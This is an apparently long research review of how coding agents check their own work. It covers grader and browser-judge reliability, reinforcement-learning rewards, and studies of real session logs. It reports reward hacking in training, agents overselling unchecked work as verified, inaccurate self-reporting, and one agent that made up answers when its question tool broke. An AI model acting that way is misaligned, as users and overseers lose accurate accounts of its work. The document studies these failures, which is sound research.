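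The maintainers rejected some of the patches only for poor code quality, so the result doesn't show that half of the patches fail the user. Other patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and the mix of reasons changed over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases in which its passing patches didn't work properly. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality.

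The maintainers' verdicts about behaviour could also be wrong. They reviewed the patches on GitHub without the automated tests that would normally accompany a review, although METR told them the patches had passed the SWE-bench grader. If they judged mainly by reading the code, they were using the lowest level of check and may have missed defects or seen some that weren't there. The study therefore measures the gap between passing the tests and satisfying an expert reviewer, which only partly overlaps with the gap between passing the tests and satisfying a user.

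The result is also hard to apply to current agents because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each model had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a review. METR suggests that better prompting could remove many of the problems.

Graders can also reject work that a user would accept. OpenAI explains that tests from a project's own history can be too strict because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change, not to accept every valid solution. METR checked a small sample of patches that had failed the tests and found this problem in only 1 of 27 issues. OpenAI found a much higher rate when it audited tasks that a model had not reliably solved.

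### Can a browser judge be trusted?

Graders that operate the page often rely on another language model for the verdict. If that model makes many mistakes, a low score may reflect its errors more than flaws in the product.

Wang and colleagues compared their browser judge with human experts on 3,576 verdicts from 50 websites. The judge agreed with the humans in 93.35% of cases. Its precision was 97.37% and its recall was 95.68%, which appears to mean that humans confirmed 97.37% of its passes, and that it passed 95.68% of what humans had passed. These rates imply roughly the following counts:

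| | The judge passed it | The judge failed it |
|---|---|---|
| A human passed it | 3,300 | 150 |
| A human failed it | 90 | 40 |

The bottom row matters most for finding defects. The humans found about 130 failures, and the judge caught only about a third of them. Of the roughly 190 failures it reported, about one in five was real. The agreement rate is high mainly because so many features worked. A judge that passed everything without opening a browser would have agreed with the humans about 96% of the time, more often than the actual judge did.

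This calculation assumes that the published precision and recall refer to passes. If they referred to failures, humans would have rejected about 96% of the features, which is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's scores. The estimate for caught failures is also uncertain because only one person annotated each verdict, and a few dozen human errors would change it a lot. But the estimate is close to that of Kong and colleagues, whose best model found 33% of the known defects in a browser.

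False alarms matter most when a product has to pass every test. An Asuka-Bench website has 48 expected outcomes on average. If the judge wrongly fails 4.3% of the outcomes that work, and its errors are independent, a perfect website has a 12% chance of passing all 48 in a single round. The real chance is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster and the benchmark can retry a test. Still, some sites counted as incomplete after three rounds may have been complete.

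The errors also make the gains from feedback harder to interpret. Some of the reports probably listed working features for the coding agent to repair. When the judge retested such a feature in the next round, it may have passed without any real improvement. Wang and colleagues extended one model's runs to eight rounds, and the score rose steadily to 100%, which they take as a sign that the feedback was free of noise. But the score is cumulative. If a test case still counts as passed after it has passed once, the score can't fall and will tend to rise even when the judge's verdicts vary at random.

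Desai and colleagues add a browser judge to ordinary tests, so the tests can still catch a backend defect that the judge misses. But because the lower result counts, a single false alarm in the browser stage can fail a working product. Such errors do more harm when developers use a browser judge's verdict as a training reward.

These problems affect language-model judges more than end-to-end grading in general. Feng and colleagues avoid most of them by scripting their final checks, even for browser applications. In the Excalidraw task, a script can drag a shape and calculate from the drawing's data whether the arrow is still attached. The result is much the same each time, and nobody has to interpret a screenshot.

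A script's author must know in advance what to click and where to find the result. That is manageable when the agent extends an existing program with known menus and data formats, but harder when it builds a new website from a vague request. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark that solved this by specifying the names of page elements in its prompts, which real users don't do. A script may also miss problems the author didn't anticipate. For example, an arrow can be correctly attached in the drawing's data and still be invisible on the screen.

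## Training experiments: what the reward can see

In training, unlike in a benchmark, the grader's scores change how the agent behaves, so if the grader misses a kind of defect, the agent can learn to miss it too. The decision model predicted that an agent gains nothing in training from checks that find only defects its grader misses. Several training experiments are relevant to this prediction, but most measured the finished software, and only a few examined the agent's own checks.

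### From a test result to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning on software tasks usually works like this:

1. The model attempts the same task several times, each time in a fresh copy of the code base.
2. When an attempt ends, the training system runs a hidden test suite on the final state of the code.
3. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails.
4. The system compares each reward with the average for that task. It then adjusts the model so that everything it wrote in the above-average attempts becomes more likely, and everything in the below-average attempts less likely.

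*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses eight attempts per task, and *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 32.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the discount code, and the hidden tests cover only the price function. Four attempts pass, so the average reward is 0.5. Subtracting that average gives each passing attempt +0.5 and each failing one −0.5, whether or not the discount works at checkout. In one of the passing attempts, the agent placed an order through the checkout, saw that the page ignored the discount, and repaired it. In another, it ran a unit test and stopped, and the customer still pays $40.

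The reward can still shape checking indirectly. For any kind of check, the total push from one group of attempts is:

**number of attempts with the check × (their pass rate − the group's pass rate)**

If four of the eight attempts included a unit test and three of those passed, the total is 4 × (0.75 − 0.5) = +1, so unit tests become more common. If two attempts opened the page and one of them passed, the total is 2 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, so the update makes page checks neither more nor less common.

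In a single group, training can reinforce or discourage a check by chance. Over thousands of tasks, these chance effects mostly average out, and training favours checks that help the agent pass the hidden tests. It can therefore reinforce a browser session that reveals a defect the tests also cover, such as a total of $39.90 caused by the price function, but not one that reveals only defects the tests miss.

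A tight step limit can even make such sessions rarer. Wu and colleagues stop each training attempt after 40 steps, and clicking through a checkout uses up some of those steps.

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task. If the reward checks only a shop's price function and all eight attempts get it right, the model would learn nothing, even if only one attempt had a working checkout page.

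### Why tests capture so little of what the user wants

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen team (2026) judges rewards by three properties. **Scalability** is whether a reward is cheap enough to produce for the huge number of attempts that training needs. **Faithfulness** is how much of the user's intent it reflects. **Robustness** is whether its verdicts stay reliable on varied inputs, and when training pushes a model to exploit its weaknesses. The team argues that most existing methods have only two of the three:

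| Source of the reward | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only in part | Relatively |
| A language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger model can exploit it |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

The team says unit tests cover "only a thin layer of intent". One reason is that someone must specify the exact expected result in advance. That is easy for a function that should return $36, but harder for a goal such as "customers should notice the discount before they pay".

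Another reason is that the reward covers only what developers happened to test. The Qwen team automatically generates training tasks from code changes on GitHub and, as in SWE-bench, uses the developers' own tests as the grader.

Some tests don't match the request. In one task the whole instruction is "do-while loop", but the tests also require support for a bitwise operator. In another, the user wants the software to load without an optional package, but the tests run unrelated plasma physics calculations. The team built an agent to filter out such tasks. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two benchmarks and left them about the same on a third. The remaining tests fit their requests better, but they are no closer to checking the user-facing effect.

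Training on tests also leads to some reward hacking. The Qwen team reports that monitoring and penalising it cut the share of runs that passed by reward hacking from 28.57% to 0.56%, averaged across three benchmarks.

### A reward that depends on how the page behaves

For web pages, the Qwen team replaced tests with judges. Its static judge is a language model that receives the source code and screenshots and scores the page against a checklist of about 26 items, covering areas such as functions, content and layout. The judge's rankings of eight models were close to people's, with a rank correlation of 0.81 for one judge model and 0.905 for another. On individual comparisons, however, the judge agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Ties may explain part of the low agreement, but agreement on individual comparisons matters more for training than the overall ranking does, because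 training rewards individual pages.

A screenshot also shows the page in only one state. In the web shop, a static judge could find a discount field and plausible source code behind it without determining whether entering SAVE10 changes the total.

The team's interactive judge tries the page out:

1. Software opens the page and lists its elements and keyboard controls, and the system prepares a checklist from the user's request.
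2. A model plans a complete series of actions, such as typing into a field, clicking a button and scrolling.
3. A Playwright server carries out the actions in a live browser and records the screen, the changes to the page and any error messages.
4. A judge model scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklist.

Planning all the actions at once takes less compute than having a model choose each click after seeing the result of the last one, and it keeps errors from building up. But the plan can't change if something unexpected happens. If typing SAVE10 opened an unexpected window, the remaining clicks could miss their targets, and the judge might fail a page that works.

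The team then trained models by reinforcement learning with two kinds of static judge and with the interactive one. Models trained with static judges learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer styling and script code. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and scores on test tasks were higher. The team's explanation is that the interactive judge rewards what the page does, so padding the code doesn't help. This is plausible, although the judge also reads the source code, so padding could still affect its scores. Because the team tracked the test scores throughout training, an automated judge probably produced them, and a model trained with a similar judge would have had an advantage in the comparison.

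In a separate experiment, an unfinished version of the Qwen3.7-Plus model generated four candidates for each task, the interactive judge filtered them, and the model trained on the remaining pages. Its score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on QwenWebBench, an automated benchmark, rose from 1509 to 1545.

The second gain is modest. On the benchmark's chess-style rating scale, a 36-point lead corresponds to winning about 55% of direct comparisons. When the team repeated parts of the evaluation for the same model, the ratings differed by up to 30 points. The interactive judge also appears to score this benchmark, so it may have both chosen the training data and graded the result. The human evaluation is better evidence, but the team reports no control model trained on pages chosen at random or by a static judge, so some of the improvement may come from additional training.

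In both experiments, the models apparently wrote each page in a single response and couldn't open it, so training with the reward improved their first drafts but couldn't teach them to check the page.

### When the judge takes the easy check

A judge that can run software may still score it without doing so. The Qwen team used an agent to inspect and score whole programs that a model had built from descriptions. The agent often read the code without running anything. After the team changed the prompt to make the agent run tests, it mostly tested individual functions and sometimes gave high scores to programs with basic faults such as failed imports. The team then asked for end-to-end checks as well.

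Using up to four programs for each of 104 tasks, the team measured how often the agent gave its top score to the program that did best on the original project's tests. The request for end-to-end checks raised this share from 57.9% to 63.9%. Further changes to the prompt raised it to 67.4%, but a version with even more rules lowered it to 59.6%.

The agent seems to have lacked the disposition to run the whole program, since it was able to do so and did better when told to. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because a rise of six percentage points on about 100 tasks could be partly chance, and the agent relied on reading the code partly because the original prompt asked for a code review. Its preference for testing single functions is stronger evidence, since it appeared after the team had asked the agent to run the code.

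A judge can also learn to assess work at the level its own training reward measures. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a model that reads the record of a coding agent's run and predicts whether the work is correct. In training, it earns +1 when its prediction matches the unit test result and −1 otherwise. If the shop's price tests pass while the checkout page is broken, this judge earns +1 for approving the work.

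### Learning from users' replies

People who use the software can report defects that nobody wrote a test for. The Qwen team collected 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at the company worked with a coding assistant. A language model rated each of the engineers' replies by what it implied about the assistant's previous round of work. Excluding the opening requests, it rated 20.0% of the rounds negative, 3.5% positive and 76.6% neutral.

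Users seldom praise working code and usually ask for the next thing, so the few positive ratings don't mean that the assistant rarely succeeded. A neutral reply could mean that the feature works or that the user hasn't tried it yet.

Some of the negative replies describe failures that an end-to-end check would have found. One user wrote, "I don't see the delete button on the page", and another reported that the height of an element was still unrestricted after a supposed fix. The team classed 56.6% of the negative replies as complaints about faulty execution and 21.1% as complaints about a misunderstood request. Better checks would help mainly with the first group, because an agent that misunderstands a request usually checks for the wrong thing too.

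The team used these ratings to make the assistant's work in the positive rounds more likely and in the negative rounds less likely. The trained assistant solved 59.8% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% after ordinary training on the same kind of data. On an internal benchmark, it solved 28.1%, compared with 14.8%.

In principle, this kind of training can affect checking in a way that a test-based reward can't. A complaint about a missing button counts against everything the agent wrote in that round, including the unit test it relied on and the message saying the work was finished. The team didn't measure whether the agent's checks changed. It scored the trained model on six kinds of behaviour, such as execution errors, omissions and inefficiency, but none was specifically about checking.

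### How training changes the agent's own checks

Ye and colleagues, most of them at Xiaomi, did measure checking. To create a training task, their system removes a working feature from an existing program and asks the agent to rebuild it. The hidden tests run the program's commands or call its public functions, and compare the results with the original's. For a command-line tool or a library, this comes close to testing the user-facing effect, so the reward covers more than isolated unit tests would. The tasks don't include operating a web page.

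Training the MiMo-V2.5 model on 5,545 of these tasks improved its results on all five outside benchmarks. On DeepSWE, for example, its pass rate rose from 10.0% to 21.7%. The agent also used a greater variety of checks. The table shows the average number of distinct verification commands it ran after its last edit:

| Tasks | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| CodeMidas training tasks | 2.03 | 2.53 |
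| SWE-bench Pro | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| ProgramBench | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Terminal-Bench | 2.01 | 2.61 |

These figures count the different checks an agent ran, including project tests, short inline checks, temporary test programs and runs of the program itself. A repeated command counts only once. The figures don't measure which layer each check tested. An agent that ran three different unit test files would score 3, while one that ran a single script to place an order through the checkout would score 1. Counting the four kinds separately would show whether the agent ran the actual program more often, and would require no further training.

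Ye and colleagues also found that attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than other attempts at the same task (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6). If the checks caused this difference, training on the test results alone would make such checks more common. But an agent may be more likely to write checks when its work is already going well.

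Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, tested more directly whether the reward matters. Their model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder, wrote both a patch and a test for it. They trained it with several different rewards, always from the same starting point and with the same tasks and number of updates. They then measured how often a patch was correct when the model's test accepted it, which they call the test's precision:

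| Reward | Tasks solved on the first attempt | Precision of the model's tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting point) | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| For correct patches | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| For correct patches and good tests | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| The same, with extra credit for the parts of a test that find faults | 43.0% | 41.7% |

The training system rewards good tests by creating faulty versions of the patch and counting how many the model's test rejects. The median test made no comparisons with an expected result before training and 11 after the full training.

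Rewarding only correct patches made the model better at repairing code but hardly improved the precision of its tests. The share of wrong patches that the tests rejected rose more, from 73.0% to 78.0%, but it reached 87.4% under the full reward. A reward for the final code can therefore improve an agent's checks somewhat, but much less than a reward for the checks themselves.

This experiment is good evidence for the training-reward explanation because it changed only the reward, and the quality of the checks changed with it. However, every check was a test within the code base, so the experiment shows that the reward affects how good those tests are, but not whether an agent would choose to open a page instead.

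Tao and colleagues also found that training can greatly improve tests. They first showed examples from a stronger model to their small Qwen test agent. They then rewarded it for writing bug-discriminating tests, and rewarded it more if the tests also distinguished good patches from bad ones. The share of tasks for which it wrote a bug-discriminating test rose from 22.2% to 62.2%. The examples may account for part of this gain. The agent's only job was to write tests, so it never had to decide whether a check was worth running.

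### Rewarding careful behaviour in general

Wu and colleagues rewarded the way an agent works, using a method they call Behavioral Self-Rewarding, so that the model could learn even when all its attempts at a task had failed. The model compares pairs of its failed attempts and picks the one with the better debugging behaviour. The better-ranked attempts gain up to 0.15 in reward and the others lose up to 0.15, so a failed attempt never earns more than a successful one.

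The criteria include whether the agent ran checks that could distinguish between possible causes. The model also receives the number of commands the agent ran after its last edit in each attempt. With this method, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 33.2% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 31.0% for a model trained the same way without it. Random bonuses of the same size brought no improvement, so the gain depended on the comparisons.

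The agent's testing barely changed. Its rate of testing after an edit rose from 30.1% to 31.1%, and its average number of tests per attempt rose from 0.75 to 0.80. If the rate is a share of attempts, the increase is about 15 of the 1,500 attempts and could easily be chance.

This doesn't show that checking is hard to train, because checks were only one of several criteria, and the bonus was small and applied only to failed attempts. Wu and colleagues also tried ranking the successful attempts, partly by whether the agent had verified its result. They left this out of their main version because it required more comparisons without raising the benchmark score. But the benchmark's hidden tests could have missed an improvement in the agent's checks.

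### A judge that learns what to check and when to stop

*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of checking whether every slide in a presentation has notes. GPT-5.4 requests a slide-by-slide comparison and never reaches a verdict. The paper's own judge, trained by reinforcement learning, looks for a slide without notes and stops when it finds one, because a single such slide is enough to answer no.

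VeriCUA uses a judge model to assess the work of agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. The judge first lists the conditions for success and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If it can't decide, it sends a request to a second model, the probe, to inspect the unresolved conditions in the live application. It can do this up to twice. Only the judge is trained, so any improvement must come from better requests and better decisions about when to stop.

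Its reward includes both sides of the trade-off in the decision model. A judge that doesn't use the probe earns more for a correct verdict, which discourages checking, but loses more for a wrong one, which penalises carelessness.

Wang and colleagues found that the trained judge agreed with the official graders in 74.08% of cases on average across desktop, mobile and web tasks, compared with 69.58% for the same small model without the training and 68.72% for GPT-5.4 with examples in its prompt. It also used 47.6% to 59.8% fewer tokens for inspection than GPT-5.4. On the web tasks, which are closest to checking a shop, training raised agreement only from 61.50% to 62.75%, although the judge had been trained only on desktop applications.

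Adding examples to the prompts of the two large models changed their average agreement by about one point at most. All these judges already had instructions to check, so a missing reminder can't explain their mistakes. They needed to choose better checks, and training helped with that.

Wang and colleagues then used VeriCUA's verdicts as the reward for training another agent. The share of tasks this agent solved at least once in four attempts rose from 43.93% to 47.14%, or nine more tasks out of 280. When an untrained version of the judge supplied the reward, the gain was five tasks. The researchers didn't report whether the agent began to check its own work more carefully.

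### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained the same model with a test-level reward and a user-level reward and then compared the checks it chooses. Mohsin and colleagues varied the reward but studied only one level of check. The Qwen team rewarded the behaviour of the finished page, but its models had no chance to check it. A direct comparison could work as follows:

1. Take two copies of one model and give both a harness with a working browser.
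2. Train them on the same web tasks, with the same number of attempts and updates. Reward one copy for passing tests of individual functions, and the other for passing scripts that operate the page.
3. Give both copies new tasks without showing them a grader or reminding them to check.
4. Record the highest level at which each copy checks its work after the last edit, and whether its checks find the defects that are there.

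Using scripts for the user-level reward would keep a browser judge's errors out of the training.

If the copy trained on page behaviour opened the page much more often, that would support the training-reward explanation. But the copy might instead learn to build pages correctly at the first attempt and pass without looking at them. The researchers would therefore have to measure how often the copy checks its work separately from the quality of the finished software.

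Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes tries. If the model opens the page in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts has an 8% chance of including at least one where it does, and a group of 32 has a 28% chance. In the Fluent UI experiment, none of the six agents that worked without the supplied tests opened its library in a browser.

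Demonstrations could solve this problem. Mohsin and colleagues, Tao and colleagues, and the VeriCUA team all trained their models on examples before starting reinforcement learning. Researchers could likewise teach both copies to open the page and try the new feature before training each with its own reward. If only the copy trained with the page-level reward kept the habit, the reward would be the likely cause. If both copies kept it, the original model had probably lacked only the habit.

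Rewarding the agent whenever it opens the page would be simpler, but it could teach the agent to load the page and do nothing else. A better reward could build on the method of Mohsin and colleagues. After the agent finishes, the training system could break the checkout in several ways, repeat the agent's browser session on each broken version, and reward the agent for every fault the session exposes. An agent that had only loaded the page would earn little reward. If the agent had entered SAVE10 and compared the total with $36, repeating its session would expose a version that still charged $40.

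## Records of real sessions: how often unchecked work is reported as done

Researchers choose the tasks in experiments and benchmarks, so logs of ordinary work are better evidence of how often agents tell real users that something works when nobody has tried it. Two studies of such logs report figures of 1.8% and 22.58%, which can't be compared directly because the studies count different things. Neither study directly counts checks made at the wrong layer.

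### What SWE-chat records

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of almost 18,000 sessions by 589 users in 707 code repositories. The users had installed Entire, a tool that stores logs of coding-agent sessions alongside the code, and had agreed to make their logs public. Each log contains the user's prompts, the agent's messages and its tool calls, and links them to the code the developer finally saved. More than 6,600 sessions also include some of the model's reasoning. The collection leaves out images that users attached, so a researcher can read a complaint about a broken page but can't see the screenshot that came with it.

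The users are early adopters working on public projects. About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code, and about 16% come from Entire's own repository. The collection more than tripled between April and September 2026, so studies that use it don't all cover the same sessions.

In one session, the agent reports a successful fix and the user replies with a screenshot because the feature is still broken. It is hard to say how often this happens. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, but this includes both changes of mind and reports of failure. A small language model labeled the prompts, and it agreed with people on whether a prompt was pushback in only 79 of 100 test cases.

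Among 20 topics, work on user interfaces had one of the two highest pushback rates, at 74%. This could be because agents never look at the page, but users also tend to have more opinions about how a page looks than about a server's code.

### Severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the AI research organisation Transluce, found that agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions, according to Baumann and colleagues, whose data it analysed. Transluce examined 8,600 transcripts, some from SWE-chat and some from its own work, so 1.8% is at most about 155 sessions.

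An agent oversells, intentionally or not, if a user who read only its messages would think the work more complete or better verified than the evidence in the transcript supports. Transluce had a language model, Claude Opus 5, compare the agent's claims with its tool results. The model flagged a claim if the evidence contradicted it, or if the agent said something worked without having tried it. An agent could avoid a flag by stating the specific gap, such as by saying it couldn't test the page, but a general invitation for the user to report problems wasn't enough.

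A case counted as severe if it had serious consequences, such as an untested change going live under a claim that it worked, or if the agent's conduct was flagrant, such as inventing a result or reading a failed test and reporting success. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up answers and saved them as the user's decisions.

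Honest mistakes with some basis in the evidence did not count as severe. The 1.8% therefore probably leaves out most cases where an agent checked at the wrong level, such as when its code passed a unit test and it sincerely concluded that the whole feature worked.

In another transcript, a user reported that a "Memories" link was missing from a dashboard, and the agent found that the new code had never gone live. The agent deployed it, then successfully created a memory and searched for it. When it requested the dashboard page, the server redirected it to the sign-in screen. The agent's summary still listed the link's presence in the sidebar under "Verified working". Its checks provided good evidence that the server worked, but no evidence that the link appeared on the page. The link may well have been there, and Transluce classed the case as non-severe overselling and considered even that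 a close call.

Transluce checked and refined its judge in several steps:

1. Claude Fable turned a short description and some annotated transcripts into detailed instructions, which the researchers edited by hand.
2. The researchers ran the judge on 100 random sessions, inspected cases it had called severe, and compared its verdicts with a small set they had labelled themselves.
3. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the best case against each severe verdict and then decided whether to overturn it.
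4. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again.

These steps mainly guard against false alarms among the severe cases and are less useful for estimating how many cases the judge missed. Transluce found omissions harder to detect than false statements, because the judge has to search the whole transcript for an action that isn't there. Transluce also saw agents that could easily have done more to verify their claims, but it didn't try to measure this neglect because it is hard to prove.

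The rate probably also depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* also describes overselling. It was written by someone who often gives agents long autonomous tasks whose results are hard to check, and who expects such tasks to make the problem more common and more visible than in typical use.

### Inaccurate reports in 22.58% of episodes

The larger figure comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, who studied 20,574 sessions as follows:

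1. They collected 14,789 sessions that developers had exported with SpecStory, a tool for saving chats with coding agents, and published on GitHub. They added 5,785 sessions from an early version of SWE-chat.
2. GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. It found 29,896.
3. In a second pass, the model removed episodes that the quoted messages didn't support, which left 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.
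4. The model gave each remaining episode one or more labels for the kind of problem. These labels matched the experts' in 84% of 100 test episodes.

In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misstated the status of its own work ("inaccurate self-reporting"), for example by describing a page's behaviour as finished when the developer immediately found that it failed.

| | Transluce | Tang and colleagues |
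|---|---|---|
| Result | 1.8% | 22.58% |
| Share of what | All SWE-chat sessions examined | Episodes in which a developer objected |
| What counts | Severe overselling | Any inaccurate report by the agent about its work |
| Must the user object? | No | Yes |

The two results are easier to compare as shares of sessions. The label applied to about 3,640 episodes, so it affected at most 17.7% of the 20,574 sessions. The true share is lower because some sessions contain several of these episodes. Transluce's restriction to severe cases could easily explain the rest of the difference, although the two studies also used different judges and partly different data.

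The label doesn't separate wrong-level checks from misread results or false reports. In about 48% of the episodes with this label, the model couldn't determine the cause. One example looks like an inadequate check. A developer asked an agent to verify a task again, item by item, and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and that "the functional chain is complete", citing the documentation, the code and some "executable verification". The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column for it.

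The agent had been asked in general terms to verify the feature. It may have run something, but it apparently hadn't added an address using the developer's database. In another session, an agent declined to take a screenshot although Playwright, a browser tool, was available. These are single cases, but they show that neither a general request to verify nor an available browser tool guarantees the right check.

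Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. Episodes per user message fell over the same period, so inaccurate reports may not have become more frequent. Some of the growth may also come from a shift towards command-line agents, whose episodes involved inaccurate self-reporting more often (26.66%, compared with 20.36% for agents in code editors). The increase was not statistically significant within either group.

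### What complaints and silence can show

A complaint can reveal an effect that the agent missed, but it doesn't show which check the agent ran. Some chat logs also leave out tool calls. In more than a third of the episodes that Tang and colleagues discarded, the model reading the logs had flagged the agent for not doing something that it might have done outside the visible chat. The researchers also shortened long agent turns, to as little as 500 characters in very long sessions, so a test command in the middle of a turn could be cut before the model read it.

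The complaint rate also depends on how a complaint is defined. In command-line sessions, most of them from SWE-chat, Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 user messages, compared with the 46 cases of pushback per 100 prompts that Baumann and colleagues counted. An episode in Tang and colleagues' count can include several complaints about the same problem, and it requires evidence that the agent departed from the request.

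Silence is even harder to interpret. It is as ambiguous as the neutral replies in the Qwen team's user-feedback data, and the user may have fixed the feature without saying so.

SWE-chat may be missing some of the worst sessions, because it doesn't include a session's log if the user abandons the agent's work entirely. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and deserved a score of zero, the average would be 58.6.

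Users also complain only about defects they notice. When the agent wrote almost all the code, an automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the user and the agent both contributed. A user who tries the page is unlikely to notice most of these.

### What developers check themselves

Developers seem to expect to make the final judgement themselves. For Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, 171 users of coding agents said who should do each of 19 tasks. Four of the tasks concern checking:

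| Task | Mainly or only the human | Both about equally | Mainly or only the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define what counts as evidence that a change works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Implement the change and check it with tests and similar tools | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Review the change for gaps, risks and problems | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Make the final judgement that it is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |

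An agent that stops once its tests pass may therefore be doing the part of the work that most of these developers would give it. The problem starts when it reports that the whole feature works, because the developer then has less reason to check. An agent also can't meet a standard of evidence that the developer never told it about.

The survey is only a rough guide to what developers do. It asked who should do each task, and its 19 tasks didn't include trying out the finished software as a user would. Ververs and colleagues recruited people through personal contacts and LinkedIn, mostly in Germany, and don't consider the sample representative.

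In their published accounts, four experienced developers who had adopted agents by 2025 described reviewing riskier changes more thoroughly, as the decision model recommends. However, 36% of the agent users surveyed said they trusted their AI tools more than themselves for many tasks, and this trust was greater among heavier users. If trust leads developers to check less, complaints could become rarer even if the agents don't improve.

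In the SWE-chat logs, users pushed back about equally often whether the agent wrote all the code or only part of it, which is some evidence that even users who leave all the writing to an agent still look at the results. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines when it wrote almost all the code, compared with 55.9% when they wrote some of it themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that the difference could reflect either better code or less scrutiny.

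When developers find a problem, they usually send it back to the agent. Only 9.33% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected had a visible resolution. Of these, the agent fixed 91.49% after the developer objected, and the developer took over in 5.52%. The agent corrected itself in only 2.99%, but this figure is a poor measure of how often agents catch their own mistakes. If an agent fixes a defect before the developer notices, the developer doesn't complain, so there is usually no episode.

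### How to measure the behaviour directly

None of these studies recorded the level of the check behind each claim of success, but SWE-chat contains much of the information needed to determine it. Researchers would have to read the individual commands, because Baumann and colleagues group tool calls mainly by program, and a call to Node, for example, could run a unit test or a browser script.

A direct measurement could treat each claim that a requested behaviour works as one case:

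1. Using only the request, write down the user-facing effect and the lowest level of check that would reach it. Doing this first prevents a later complaint from influencing the standard.
2. Find every check of that behaviour after the agent's last relevant edit and record the highest level reached. Note separately whether the check exercised the behaviour or only loaded the page, and whether it used a stand-in.
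3. Record whether a higher check was available, for example because the agent had a browser and a way to sign in, and whether the user had asked for one.
4. Compare the agent's message with its checks. "The price tests pass" may be accurate where "the discount works" goes too far.
5. Where possible, rebuild the saved code and try the behaviour. The user's reply is a weaker substitute.

Two people should label each case independently, without seeing the user's reply until the last step. The two sessions described above would look like this:

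| | The "Memories" link | The extra IP address |
|---|---|---|
| User-facing effect | The link appears in the signed-in dashboard | A user can add and save an address |
| Closest known check | A page request that ended at the sign-in screen | A code review and an unspecified executable check |
| Higher check available? | Only with a way to sign in | Unclear |
| Agent's claim | The link is verified | The functional chain is complete |
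| Outcome | Unknown | Database error |

The main result would be the share of all such claims where the agent's highest-level check stopped short of the user-facing effect. This share should include claims that turned out to be true, whereas FeatureLoop's 75.3% covers only failed runs. The scheme would also show how often a low-level check was good enough.

A sample of 400 claims, each from a different repository, would estimate a rate of 30% to within about 4.5 percentage points. With only one claim per repository, Entire's own project could not dominate the result. The fifth step would take the most work, but it is feasible for at least some sessions, because the SWE-Together benchmark already includes runnable tasks built from SWE-chat sessions.

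The third step would also roughly test the tool-cost and missing-disposition explanations in ordinary work, although developers who set up a browser for their agent may also choose different tasks.

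## Reports from teams that changed the tools and the harness

Some teams have described what happened when they gave a coding agent a browser, told it to test as a user would, or had a second agent check its work. Their reports cover longer and more realistic projects than most experiments. But hardly any include a proper comparison, and many of the teams sell the agent or tools they describe.

### A feature list written from the user's side

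In Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 had to build a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, over many sessions, each starting with no memory of the last. Claude tended to mark features as complete without testing them properly. Unless the prompt asked for more, it edited the code and sometimes ran unit tests or sent requests to the development server with curl, but did not notice that the feature didn't work end to end.

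Anthropic's remedy changed several parts of the harness:

1. In the first session, an agent expanded the request into a list of more than 200 features and marked them all as failing.
2. Each later session began with a basic test of the running site. The agent started a chat, sent a message and waited for a reply.
3. The agent then worked on one feature at a time. It had Puppeteer, a browser automation tool, and instructions to test as a human user would.
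4. The prompt allowed it to change only a feature's status in the list, and only after careful testing.

One entry in the list, for the "New Chat" button, requires the agent to open the main page, click the button, and check that a new conversation opens with the welcome screen and appears in the sidebar. Neither a unit test nor a curl request can complete these steps, so before the agent writes any code, the list already requires a check through the user interface.

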